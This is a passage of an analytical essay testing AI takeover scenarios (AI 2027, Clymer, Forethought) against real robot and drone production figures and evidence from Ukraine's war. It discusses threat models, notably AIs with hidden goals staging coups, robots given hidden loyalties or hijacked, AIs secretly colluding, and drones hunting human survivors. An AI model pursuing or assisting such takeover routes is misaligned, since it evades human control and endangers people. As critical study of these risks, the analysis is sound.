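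Volume output is much further off. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October Tesla had installed most of a line for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Musk expected to need at least another year to reach that rate. Full output would therefore come at least 21 months after the announcement. Tesla's engineers are still changing the hand, whose fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear. They also doubt the reliability of some custom gears, and the AI needs more work.

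Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how fast it can be built. In a call transcript on AllMind, Musk says a new electric car can use existing suppliers for its wheels, windows and body panels, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain". Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. This weakens every comparison with a converted car plant, including the wartime one, because converting a plant doesn't provide suppliers for the new product.

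RoboFab, a factory owned by the American firm Agility, has 70,000 square feet of floor space and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Its target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot each year. A car plant makes about 0.1 cars per square foot each year, so at that rate a converted car plant would make roughly one robot for every car it used to make.

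This happens to match the unexplained ratio in *AI 2027*, but the evidence is thin because RoboFab is far from its target and a larger plant might use its space better. If Fremont's line works as planned, it would make 83,000 robots a month in the space that two car models used to occupy, so twelve such lines would make a million a month.

Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, which 40,000 people could build and 40,000 to 120,000 could run. The estimate for running the factories may be too low, since RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Large plants usually need fewer workers per robot, but a build-up on this scale might still require training several hundred thousand people.

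### Gearboxes

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg, so it needs a gearbox, called a reducer, between the motor and the joint to trade speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and they must be very precise, since any looseness at the shoulder makes the hand miss its target.

The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, which suit joints such as the thighs. Denain and Rivière assume six per humanoid, so the entire supply would be enough for 500,000 robots. They also assume four cycloidal reducers per robot, which are common in elbows, and the world makes two million of those a year, so the limit is the same. The supply of strain wave reducers would be enough for a million humanoids a year, and that of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, for 1.25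 million. Servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Other industries need these parts too, so the real limits are lower. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

Better hands could worsen the shortage. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. Warehouse robots may not need such hands, and good software has sometimes made up for a simple gripper.

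The supply of reducers can also grow. They need accuracy to within micrometres, but factories can make them without the clean rooms that computer chips require. Existing plans point to a fourfold increase by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise that to 10- to 30-fold, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Taking factories and parts together, they estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

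| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | more than 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than those based on wartime growth rates alone, because manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. Drone production can grow sooner, since makers don't need specialised plants to start.

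### A million robots a month

Whether the main figure in *AI 2027* is extreme depends on what counts as a robot:

| What counts | World output per month in 2025 | Increase needed to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids only | 1,300 | 750-fold |
| Humanoids, four-legged robots and arms | 56,000 | 18-fold |
| The same, plus drones | 1.4 million | none |
| The same, plus drones and wheeled robots | 4.1 million | none |

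A million humanoids a month is 12 million a year. Output would have to double roughly every four months for three years or more to reach that rate by the end of 2028 from the 2025 level. In 2026 it has doubled about every seven months. In *AI 2027*, most of the growth has to happen in 2028, after superintelligence arrives. If humanoid makers were producing 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière suppose, output would have to grow 60-fold in a year, doubling every two months. To reach the same rate by mid-2028, the date in the slowdown ending, it would have to double every month.

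Parts would also be a serious problem. Twelve million humanoids would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times the present supply. Denain and Rivière think supply could plausibly grow that much in three years under ordinary managers, but the race ending allows only one year.

The world was already making more than a million robots a month before *AI 2027* appeared, by the broadest definition of "robot". Most were toys, camera drones and vacuum cleaners, which wouldn't make an AI self-sufficient. *AI 2027* counts only new kinds of robot.

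But the scenario's total includes self-driving vehicles. If every car American plants build came with the sensors and software to drive itself, the United States could reach a million a month without converting any plants. These cars could move materials, but they couldn't do work like repairing a power station.

A fairer test is to count humanoids, four-legged robots and arms together, since these machines could do most industrial work. The world might make about 1.4 million of them a year by the end of 2027, if humanoids and four-legged robots follow Denain and Rivière's assumptions and arms continue their slow existing trend. Production would then have to grow nearly ninefold in one year to reach 12 million, about twice the fastest wartime rate in Denain and Rivière's table. Human managers would find that very difficult, but superintelligent ones might plausibly achieve it. The race ending's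 figure is therefore ambitious if it includes all three kinds of robot, and very hard to believe if it includes only humanoids.

*AI 2027* doesn't specify how many of the million robots are humanoids. If a quarter were, the world would need six times its present supply of planetary reducers, and if half were, it would need 12 times. Immobile machine tools don't need robot joints, but they do need their own motors, bearings and controls, and Denain and Rivière don't estimate how fast manufacturers could expand production of those parts.

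### Company fleets

In a footnote to its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* says that by 2027 several technology companies, such as Tesla, will have large fleets of robots and the factories to make them. In the scenario, data from these robots' real work helps the AIs design better ones.

Chinese makers have made substantial progress toward the robot production the scenario describes. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Unitree shipped more than 7,000 in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨. Tesla, the scenario's example, is behind them. It once aimed to make 5,000 Optimus robots in a year, according to Quartr's *Tesla All-Hands summary*, but it has disclosed no production figure for 2026.

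Tesla also has no fleet of robots to learn from. Lambert reports that the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". It expects to deliver robots to other companies only around the end of 2027. If that goes well, Tesla could have a large fleet by the time superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*, but most of its robots would still be in training. The scenario doesn't specify how many robots count as "large", so its prediction could come true with 20,000 or 200,000.

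The location of these fleets is a bigger problem for the story. IDC puts China's share of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 78%, and the Chinese industry group that 廖 cites claims 97%. During the arms race in *AI 2027*, American plants might have to do without Chinese gearboxes. Denain and Rivière describe Chinese suppliers, robot makers and customers working in the same industrial areas, which lets them improve designs quickly. Japanese firms also make precision gearboxes but have been slower to change. A conversion that takes five months with nearby suppliers could take much longer if those suppliers are in an enemy country.

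### The other scenarios' counts

Clymer's story has one humanoid for every million people in August 2026, or about 8,000. The real number was larger. Adding the 16,000 made in 2025 to Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 and two months of the third quarter gives about 48,000, before subtracting any that have broken. That is six times Clymer's figure, or one for every 170,000 people. AgiBot alone had made more than twice Clymer's worldwide total.

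Correcting the error makes the scenario slightly more plausible. Starting from 48,000, the number of robots would have to double about once a year, rather than every eight months, to exceed a million human labourers by early 2031. However, Clymer assumes that AI has solved the software problem and that the robots can do useful work, while most real ones can't yet do much. If manufacturing and logistics had taken 18% of the 48,000, about 8,600 would be in factories and warehouses, which is coincidentally close to Clymer's number.

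Laine's early figures hold up better. If the fourth quarter of 2026 is like the third, the world will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. Reaching the 40 million he expects in 2033 would then take a doubling about every nine months, slower than the pace in 2026. His path is consistent with Denain and Rivière, who consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges. IDC's forecast of about 750,000 in 2030 is lower, but output could still reach the 2.5 million Laine's path implies for 2031 if it grew from there as fast as he assumes. He did not base his numbers on factory data, so the match is partly luck.

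In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, replacing the first dead workers takes seven million androids a month, or 84 million a year. Denain and Rivière think making even 15 million humanoids a year would be very hard three years after a demand shock, and they don't assume that a tenth of the factory staff have just died, as they have in the story.

The world already makes millions of drones a year, so the lower end of Aschenbrenner's "millions or billions" would not require an extraordinary expansion of industry, at least for drones of ordinary size. At the upper end, Denain and Rivière think a billion a year by the end of 2030 would be hard to reach, mainly because propeller makers would have to expand so much. Laine gives the American military hundreds of millions of small drones by 2034, which is between the two, but the United States would have to secure a large share of world output.

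### What better managers could change

The production records here were all set under human managers and may yet be beaten. They also indicate how much time ordinary managers waste. Tesla built a plant in Shanghai in eight months, while a similar project in the West usually takes two years or more, so roughly two thirds of the Western schedule is avoidable even without superintelligence.

The harder question is how much of the remaining eight months is physical. Suppose AI managers did all the planning, ordering and problem-solving ten times as fast as people, but couldn't hurry the parts of the job that consist of waiting for machines to arrive, concrete to set or gears to wear out in tests. If a share *p* of the old schedule is such waiting, the new schedule lasts *p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ 10 of the old one. Applied to the 21 months that Tesla needs at Fremont, this gives:

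| Share of the schedule that is physical waiting | New schedule |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4 months |
| 25% | about 7 months |
| 50% | about 12 months |

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which allows four or five months, is feasible only if the physical share is little more than a tenth. The race ending is feasible with a share of up to about half. No production record shows which is right, but Fremont gives some clues. Much of Tesla's remaining delay comes from the AI and the design of the hand, problems that superintelligent engineers might solve before any work at the factory begins. Installing most of the line took up to nine months, and this looks harder to shorten. Durability tests also take time. The surest way to learn whether a gear lasts a year is to run it for a year, though engineers can shorten the test by overloading the gear and simulating the rest.

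Superintelligent engineers could also design around a gearbox shortage, by building robots with fewer joints or controlling them precisely enough to make do with loose gearboxes. Denain and Rivière's limits apply to present designs, so the shortage could be less severe than they estimate. But new designs usually need new parts, and Musk complains that the new parts in Optimus have no existing suppliers. AIs that depart further from existing robots to avoid the shortage would therefore have to build more of the supply chain from nothing.

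Good management of a single plant also helps least with suppliers. A converted car plant can't finish a robot until the gearbox maker has expanded, and the gearbox maker first needs grinding machines from a toolmaker that may be short of them too. AIs phoning every supplier would prevent many delays and wrong orders, but they would not produce more grinding machines. The slowdown ending requires output to grow tenfold within months, while even Davidson and Hadshar allow a few years for such an increase.

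## What drones in large numbers have achieved in war

Even if factories met their production targets, the machines might not be able to do what the scenarios require, which is to kill soldiers in the open, take and hold ground, disable nuclear forces and find scattered survivors. The war in Ukraine is the best test so far because it has used up millions of small drones. They kill exposed soldiers very effectively but have won little ground. There is much less evidence on whether drones can disable nuclear forces or find survivors.

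### Killing soldiers in the open

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The 2024 figure is probably too low, because the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had already put Ukraine's losses at 10,000 a month in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*.

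Drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, up from under 10% four years earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026), which cites Reuters. Molloy gives the same share and credits drones with 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. These shares are rough because pilots film their strikes, which makes drone hits easier to count than artillery hits, and because a filmed hit is not always a kill. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because the Russians recover and repair many of them.

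Ukraine's general staff claimed that Russia lost roughly 35,000 killed and wounded a month in 2025. If that is right and drones caused 80% of those losses, Ukraine used about seven drones for each casualty they caused. Some of those drones scouted, carried supplies or attacked vehicles, so the number of attack drones per casualty was probably lower.

Clymer's story depends most on this kind of fighting. If U3's disease left 100,000 American and Chinese soldiers alive, killing or wounding all of them at Ukraine's rate of about seven drones per casualty would take about 700,000 drones. Ukraine, which has more than 500 drone makers, uses that many in three and a half months. U3 would have to build them on production lines in hidden bases.

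The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank cited in *Engines of war*, estimates that manually piloted attack drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time. Software that locks on to the target for the last stretch of the flight, sometimes from two kilometres away, can raise the rate to 70–80%. A hit would then take one or two drones instead of five to ten.

Ukrainian pilots are less enthusiastic. One experienced commander told Watling that automatic lock brings a "massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets if the pilot still has a video signal. Both accounts could be right, since the software may do better than a pilot whose signal the Russians have jammed but worse than one who still has video.

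### Taking and holding ground

Laine's robot soldiers and Aschenbrenner's robot armies would have to occupy and hold territory as well as kill, and in Ukraine infantry still do the occupying and holding. Watling describes how the most successful Ukrainian units attack, usually over five to ten days. Drones survey a sector, mine its supply routes, strike its defenders and then hover overhead so that nobody dares to move. Guns, rockets and armed ground robots fire on the trenches while infantry drive up in armoured vehicles and clear the trenches with grenades. Fresh infantry then dig new positions.

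Small attack drones are not enough on their own because they carry too little explosive to destroy many targets, fly badly in poor weather and are fairly easy to shoot down. Soldiers can protect a position against them, and jamming can keep radio-controlled ones out of an area. A suitably modified tank can survive 10 to 15 hits with damage that its crew can repair. Drones trailing a fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming, but the enemy can still find and attack their pilots.

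Drones also need many people to operate them. Each attack drone has its own pilot, who must stay in one place while flying it, and a team has to arm it and keep its controls working. A reconnaissance team has up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment. Ground robots are easier to drive from far away, since a two-second video delay matters little at 15 km/h, but a maintenance crew still has to dig in near the front. Watling estimates that an attack by one company is likely to need a battalion's worth of support.

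In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots during an assault without infantry. This shows that machines can sometimes take a position alone, but not that they can hold one for months.

### Why millions of drones have not decided the war

The main reason is that both sides have drones. CNAS, an American think tank, found in an early study of the war that Ukraine kept finding new uses for drones and that Russia quickly copied the successful ones. Each side also attacks the other's drones and pilots. According to ThePrint, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that its interceptor drones neutralised 33,000 drones in March 2026 alone. Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators, but Forces News reports that RUSI's analysts found such improvements had not given Russia a greater foothold.

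Drones also tend to favour the defender. Ukraine's drones cover a belt about 30 km deep along the front, and an attacking force has to bring its food, fuel and ammunition through it. The attackers soon run short and slow down, which gives the defenders time to recover.

This advantage has limits. The Institute for the Study of War says Russian drones disrupted Ukrainian supply lines enough to help Russia advance in several places in 2025. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that Ukraine was a world leader in using drones and yet "is still being pushed back". By 2026 the advances had slowed, and a Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's spring offensive had achieved "literally nothing". Ukraine is also short of infantry, and its senior drone officers told Watling that they use attack drones inefficiently because they lack other weapons. The war is therefore better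 evidence of how drones perform as a substitute for an army than as part of a well-equipped one.

A superintelligence might use the same machines much more effectively. Ukrainian operators can see far more targets than they can hit, and an AI that flew every drone itself would not run out of pilots. It could also time its jamming to avoid bringing down its own drones, which human units often fail to do.

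The best evidence for this argument is how much human coordination already achieves. Ukrainian officers estimate that an attacking force loses 5–10% of its strength in a successful attack by the step-by-step method, and can lose up to 50% in a failed attack without it. These figures come from only two commanders, and comparing successes with failures exaggerates the benefit. Many other Ukrainian units lack the training or resources to attack this way, so coordination may explain only part of the difference. An AI would have another advantage if it had no soldiers to protect. As one Ukrainian officer said of the Russians, "they set out to kill while we must kill and save our people".

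Coordination would not make a battery last longer or let a small warhead break concrete. It would also matter less against an opponent with an equally good AI. *AI 2027* avoids a stalemate because the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to work together, which leaves no competent opponent. Clymer's U3 faces only armies that have lost most of their people and missiles.

### Disabling nuclear forces

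In Aschenbrenner's scenario, drones disarm a nuclear rival, and the few thousand undersea drones in *AI 2027* would help do the same. The closest real case is Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to the bases and launched them by remote control. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

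The attack shows that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft thousands of kilometres behind the front, and that secrecy can matter more than numbers. But the attack took about 18 months to prepare, and bombers standing in the open are the easiest nuclear weapons to hit. A missile in a silo sits under a steel and concrete door weighing around 100 tonnes, and Ukraine's drones often fail to destroy even a dugout.

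Few drones get through when the defender expects an attack. Russia can shoot down most long-range drones around the sites it chooses to protect, though it cannot protect everything, according to a RUSI study described by Euromaidan Press (2025). When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about ten arrive, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, landing ten drones on each of 1,000 nuclear sites would take 100,000 to 150,000 drones, far fewer than Aschenbrenner's "millions or billions". At Ukraine's prices of $20,000 to $80,000 each, they would cost between $2 billion and $12 billion, which a large country could afford. However, ten small warheads would not open a missile silo.

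Submarines are harder still, because a disarming strike has to catch nearly all of them. If a rival had ten at sea and an attacker had a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten would be about 60%. No navy has shown that it can follow every enemy missile submarine at once. A superintelligence might find a way to do this, but it would need better sensors more than extra drones.

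### Mouse-sized and insect-sized drones

Aschenbrenner's drones might instead attack the people who command the weapons, which takes much less explosive. Drones the weight of a mouse already exist. British troops in Afghanistan used an early version of the Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter with a camera, from about 2012. Anything much smaller is still in the laboratory:

| Aircraft | Status | Weight | Flight time | Range |
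|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet 3 | In military service | 33 g | 25 minutes | 2 km |
| Black Hornet, early version | Formerly in military service | about 18 g | 20–25 minutes | about 1.5 km |
| CoulombFly, solar-powered | Laboratory, 2024 | 4.2 g | About an hour in strong sunlight | Test flights only |
| DelFly Micro, flapping wings | Laboratory, 2008 | 3 g | About 3 minutes | Test flights only |
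| RoboBee X-Wing, flapping wings | Laboratory, 2019 | 0.26 g | Under a second, under bright lamps | Test flights only |

A drone's flight time is its battery energy divided by the power it uses. The power needed to hover is:

*P* = (*mg*)^(3/2) ÷ (*η* × √(2*ρA*))

Here *mg* is the drone's weight in newtons, *ρ* is the density of air, *A* is the area the rotor sweeps and *η* is the efficiency of the rotor and motor. A 20-gram drone with a 12-centimetre rotor and an efficiency of 30% needs about 1.8 watts to hover. Suppose its camera, radio and computer use another watt, and that 6 of its 20 grams are a lithium battery storing 0.2 watt-hours per gram. Its flight time is:

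6 g × 0.2 Wh per g ÷ 2.8 W ≈ 0.43 hours, or about 26 minutes

This is close to what the Black Hornet achieves. At 5 metres a second, the drone could fly about 8 km one way in still air, and a headwind of the same speed would stop it. To reach command posts hundreds of kilometres inside a country, the drones would need carriers, such as Ukraine's lorries or larger aircraft, which an enemy can look for. A drone that landed to recharge from solar cells could travel farther in stages, but it would spend days in the open.

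Insect-sized drones, such as the ones that poison infantry in *AI 2027*, are much further off. The RoboBee X-Wing needs about 120 milliwatts to fly. If 30% of its weight were a battery as good as the one above, it could fly for about eight minutes, with no power left for a camera or computer. Batteries that small store less energy per gram, so the actual flight would be shorter.

But mosquitoes are far lighter, and they can fly, navigate and find people. They run on sugar and fat, and fat holds about fifty times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery. A superintelligence might learn to build a machine that does something similar. *AI 2027* allows it about a year, and no existing aircraft is evidence that it could be done that quickly.

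### Finding scattered survivors

In *AI 2027*, drones kill the few people who survive the engineered diseases. The nearest real case is in southern Ukraine. According to Tugendhat in *Drone Wars*, UN investigators concluded that Russian drones were attacking civilians along a 185-mile stretch of the Dnipro River in a coordinated effort to drive them out. Emptying towns in known locations is much easier than finding people who are hiding, and many of those who fled are still alive.

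The front suggests how hard the search would be. Watling reports that Russian soldiers regularly get through the drone belt in groups of two to five by holding thermal sheets away from their bodies to hide their heat. Many die on the way, but others reach Ukrainian positions across one of the most closely watched strips of land in the world.

If the belt is 30 km deep and about 1,000 km long, Ukraine uses roughly seven drones a month for each square kilometre. Covering all the world's land outside Antarctica at that density would take about 900 million drones a month, compared with the 16 million made worldwide in all of 2025. Hunting for survivors could require far fewer, since a reusable drone can search a large area and nobody would be shooting at it.

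An AI that had won would also have no deadline for finding survivors. People in a bunker eventually run out of food, and a submarine crew eventually has to come ashore. The drones in *AI 2027* might need decades to find everyone, but the survivors could do little harm to an AI that no longer needed human labour.

### Replicator

The scenarios in which armed forces acquire the machines themselves assume that they can do so quickly. The Pentagon tried to with Replicator, a program launched in August 2023 to offset China's larger forces with cheap autonomous drones. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, DefenseScoop (2025) reports. By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service review described by WTMA (2025). The exact number is secret, but any number in the hundreds is less than half the goal, even if "multiple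 thousands" meant only 2,000.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator, the Pentagon's drone programme, had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft. Officials also pointed to thousands more drones on contract, MeriTalk reports, and supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme had changed how the Pentagon buys weapons. But it had software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays, according to WJBC.

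Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had less than two years to deliver when it took over. It is focusing on larger, longer-range attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). Other American targets are far higher. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aimed for hundreds of thousands of small drones by 2027, and in November 2025 the Army said it wanted at least a million within two to three years.

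Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones in an average month of 2025, so no physical limit kept the United States to a few hundred. Ukraine's drones were mostly simpler than the American ones, and Ukraine was fighting for survival. An arms race with China might give the Pentagon similar urgency, as it does in *AI 2027*, and AI could help with the software. But in Laine's scenario, American forces have hundreds of millions of small drones by 2034. If the Army reached a million in 2028, the number would still have to double about every nine months to reach 200 million by 2034.

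### When a few machines are enough

All these comparisons assume that somebody fights back. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small force can take over a country if the rest of the army does not intervene. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and gives three examples of small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. Other troops may stay in barracks because they fear bloodshed, do not know what is happening or think the coup already has wide support.

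Gabon is a poor example because French troops restored the president within about two days. The coup also took place in 1964, not 1963 as Forethought states. Forethought picks cases in which the plotters at least briefly took power, but a list of failed coups would also include many small forces. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

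Military robots could remove that protection, because a plotter would no longer need soldiers to obey. Forethought describes four ways to get control of enough robots. A leader could have them built to follow one person's orders, a developer could give them a hidden loyalty, a hacker could seize them, or a company with its own robot factories could build a force in secret. All but the last require an army to have deployed robots already. A hacker might succeed by disabling some of the robots and using the rest. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws.

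Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but adds that an AI with hidden goals could help with such a coup and later take power itself. Who controlled the machines would then matter much more than how many there were. A few battalions are perhaps 2,000 soldiers, about a hundredth of the robot army that *AI 2027* implies for May 2028. The drone-assisted coup in China in that scenario's slowdown ending is therefore plausible even with few drones, because AI systems already run much of the state.

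A coup would also leave the economy working, so an AI could go on using human labour while it built robots. But soldiers who stand aside for a new president might not do so for an AI, so it would probably have to rule through a human leader. A coup would give the AI control of only one country. To take over the world, it would need to repeat the coup in every other nuclear-armed state or, as in *AI 2027*, make a deal with the AI that runs that state.

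## Expert disputes over how soon and how many

Nobody has yet built machines that can run an economy without people, so any estimate of when they will arrive relies on judgement. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who disagree strongly about the timing, explained their reasoning in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lee writes about AI and has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

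### Ten years or fifty

Their subject was self-sufficient AI. Cotra (2026) had proposed it in January, in *Self-sufficient AI*, as a clearer milestone than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which some people think already exists. To pass her test, AIs would have to be able to keep the power stations running if a plague killed everyone tomorrow, repair whatever broke, and grow in number by mining quartz, refining it into silicon and making new chips.

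Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already defined AGI in a similar way, according to Coinlive, as an AI that could continue civilisation in a robot body if all humans suddenly disappeared. In Buterin's test the AI is given a robot body, so it could pass years before it passed Cotra's test.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

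Lee's main evidence is that simpler machines have spread slowly. Six years before the debate he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee can't name any breakthrough they needed. He suspects that thin profits and maintenance costs held them back. These are good reasons to expect slow growth in an ordinary market, but they apply less to an arms race in which governments waive the rules and pay whatever the machines cost.

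Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and mental work in parallel and that AI will become much more intelligent. In a later post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says that an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep it going without people, however badly, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and supremacy about three years after that. The production of AI, from power stations to chip plants, would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate.

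Cotra and Lee also have different numbers of robots in mind, millions for her and 100 million to a billion humanoids for him, but this explains little of the gap between their dates. About 70,000 humanoids will have been made in 2025 and 2026. If they were already good enough and their number doubled every year, there would be 10 million in about seven years and a billion in about fourteen. Lee allows only 10 to 20 years to get from a first prototype with human abilities to his total, so his median implies that the prototype is 30 to 40 years away.

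### Brains or bodies

Most humanoid robots do little useful work today. Cotra thinks bad software is the main reason, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks AI could have the necessary mental abilities within ten years but would still lack adequate bodies.

If Cotra is right, a software update could turn much of the existing stock of robots into workers almost at once. But if today's robots are of little use to an AI, as Lee argues, useful ones would have to be built from scratch to a better design.

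Recent tests mostly support Cotra. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten more attempts, each in a new room. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 later attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Both controlled the same body, so software alone accounts for the difference.

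Four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It always managed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, fit a part onto a cart and walk to its goal, and every other model also walked to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

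A simulated robot also never wears out, and simulated cloth only roughly behaves like cloth. One way to find out why the laundry task failed would be to have a person control the same simulated body. If the person could load the machine, the problem would be in the software. If not, it would be in the hands or the simulator.

Robot control systems have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into an index of the odds that the best control system would beat an earlier one, π0. Those odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising only 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026. A ninefold rise turns an even contest into nine wins out of ten. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in the same three months, after a year without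 measurable progress. Robot hardware can't have improved much in so short a time. But Playground also finds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Google DeepMind has tested its newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, on a real production line. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line.

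The trial measured one repetitive job that the robot had been specially trained to do. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance a lot and that performance fell only slightly on the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. If the 96% applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a container would be right about two times in three. People in the factory can correct the other third, but a self-sufficient AI would need robots that noticed and fixed their own mistakes.

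Language models can also misunderstand where they are and what they are doing. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The written answers were nearly always safe. In the simulations, one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. The results suggest that a model can give the right answer in writing and still fail to recognise the same situation through a robot's cameras.

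### Hands and wear

Lee's case for the body rests largely on the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she summarised it, engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's hand. She also gave the usual reply, that robots can use other senses. Self-driving cars, for example, make up for weaker vision with radar and lasers.

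Google DeepMind's results from July show how much a robot hand's success varies by task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists its scores. With a many-fingered hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. The bulb results suggest that the fingers are strong and mobile enough to turn a bulb and that the trouble is lining up the thread. Either better touch sensing or better software might solve that, so the scores don't settle the dispute.

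Lee concedes that robots may not need good hands. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This approach would depend on reliability, his other main worry, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor cannot replace a person who can work for decades.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling in the production of good robots, as forecasters do with solar panels. Lee agreed that production and cost follow predictable curves once they get going, but he thinks reliability is much harder to predict. He said that Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

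How long robots last could matter as much as how fast factories make them. If output is constant, the number of working robots levels off at output multiplied by working life. Factories making a million robots a month would sustain 120 million working robots if each lasted ten years, 12 million if each lasted one year and only about 230,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would raise the last figure, but they would also take up robot labour.

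### The workers who are hardest to replace

An AI with plenty of good robots might still not know how to run everything. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Experts call this unwritten skill tacit knowledge.

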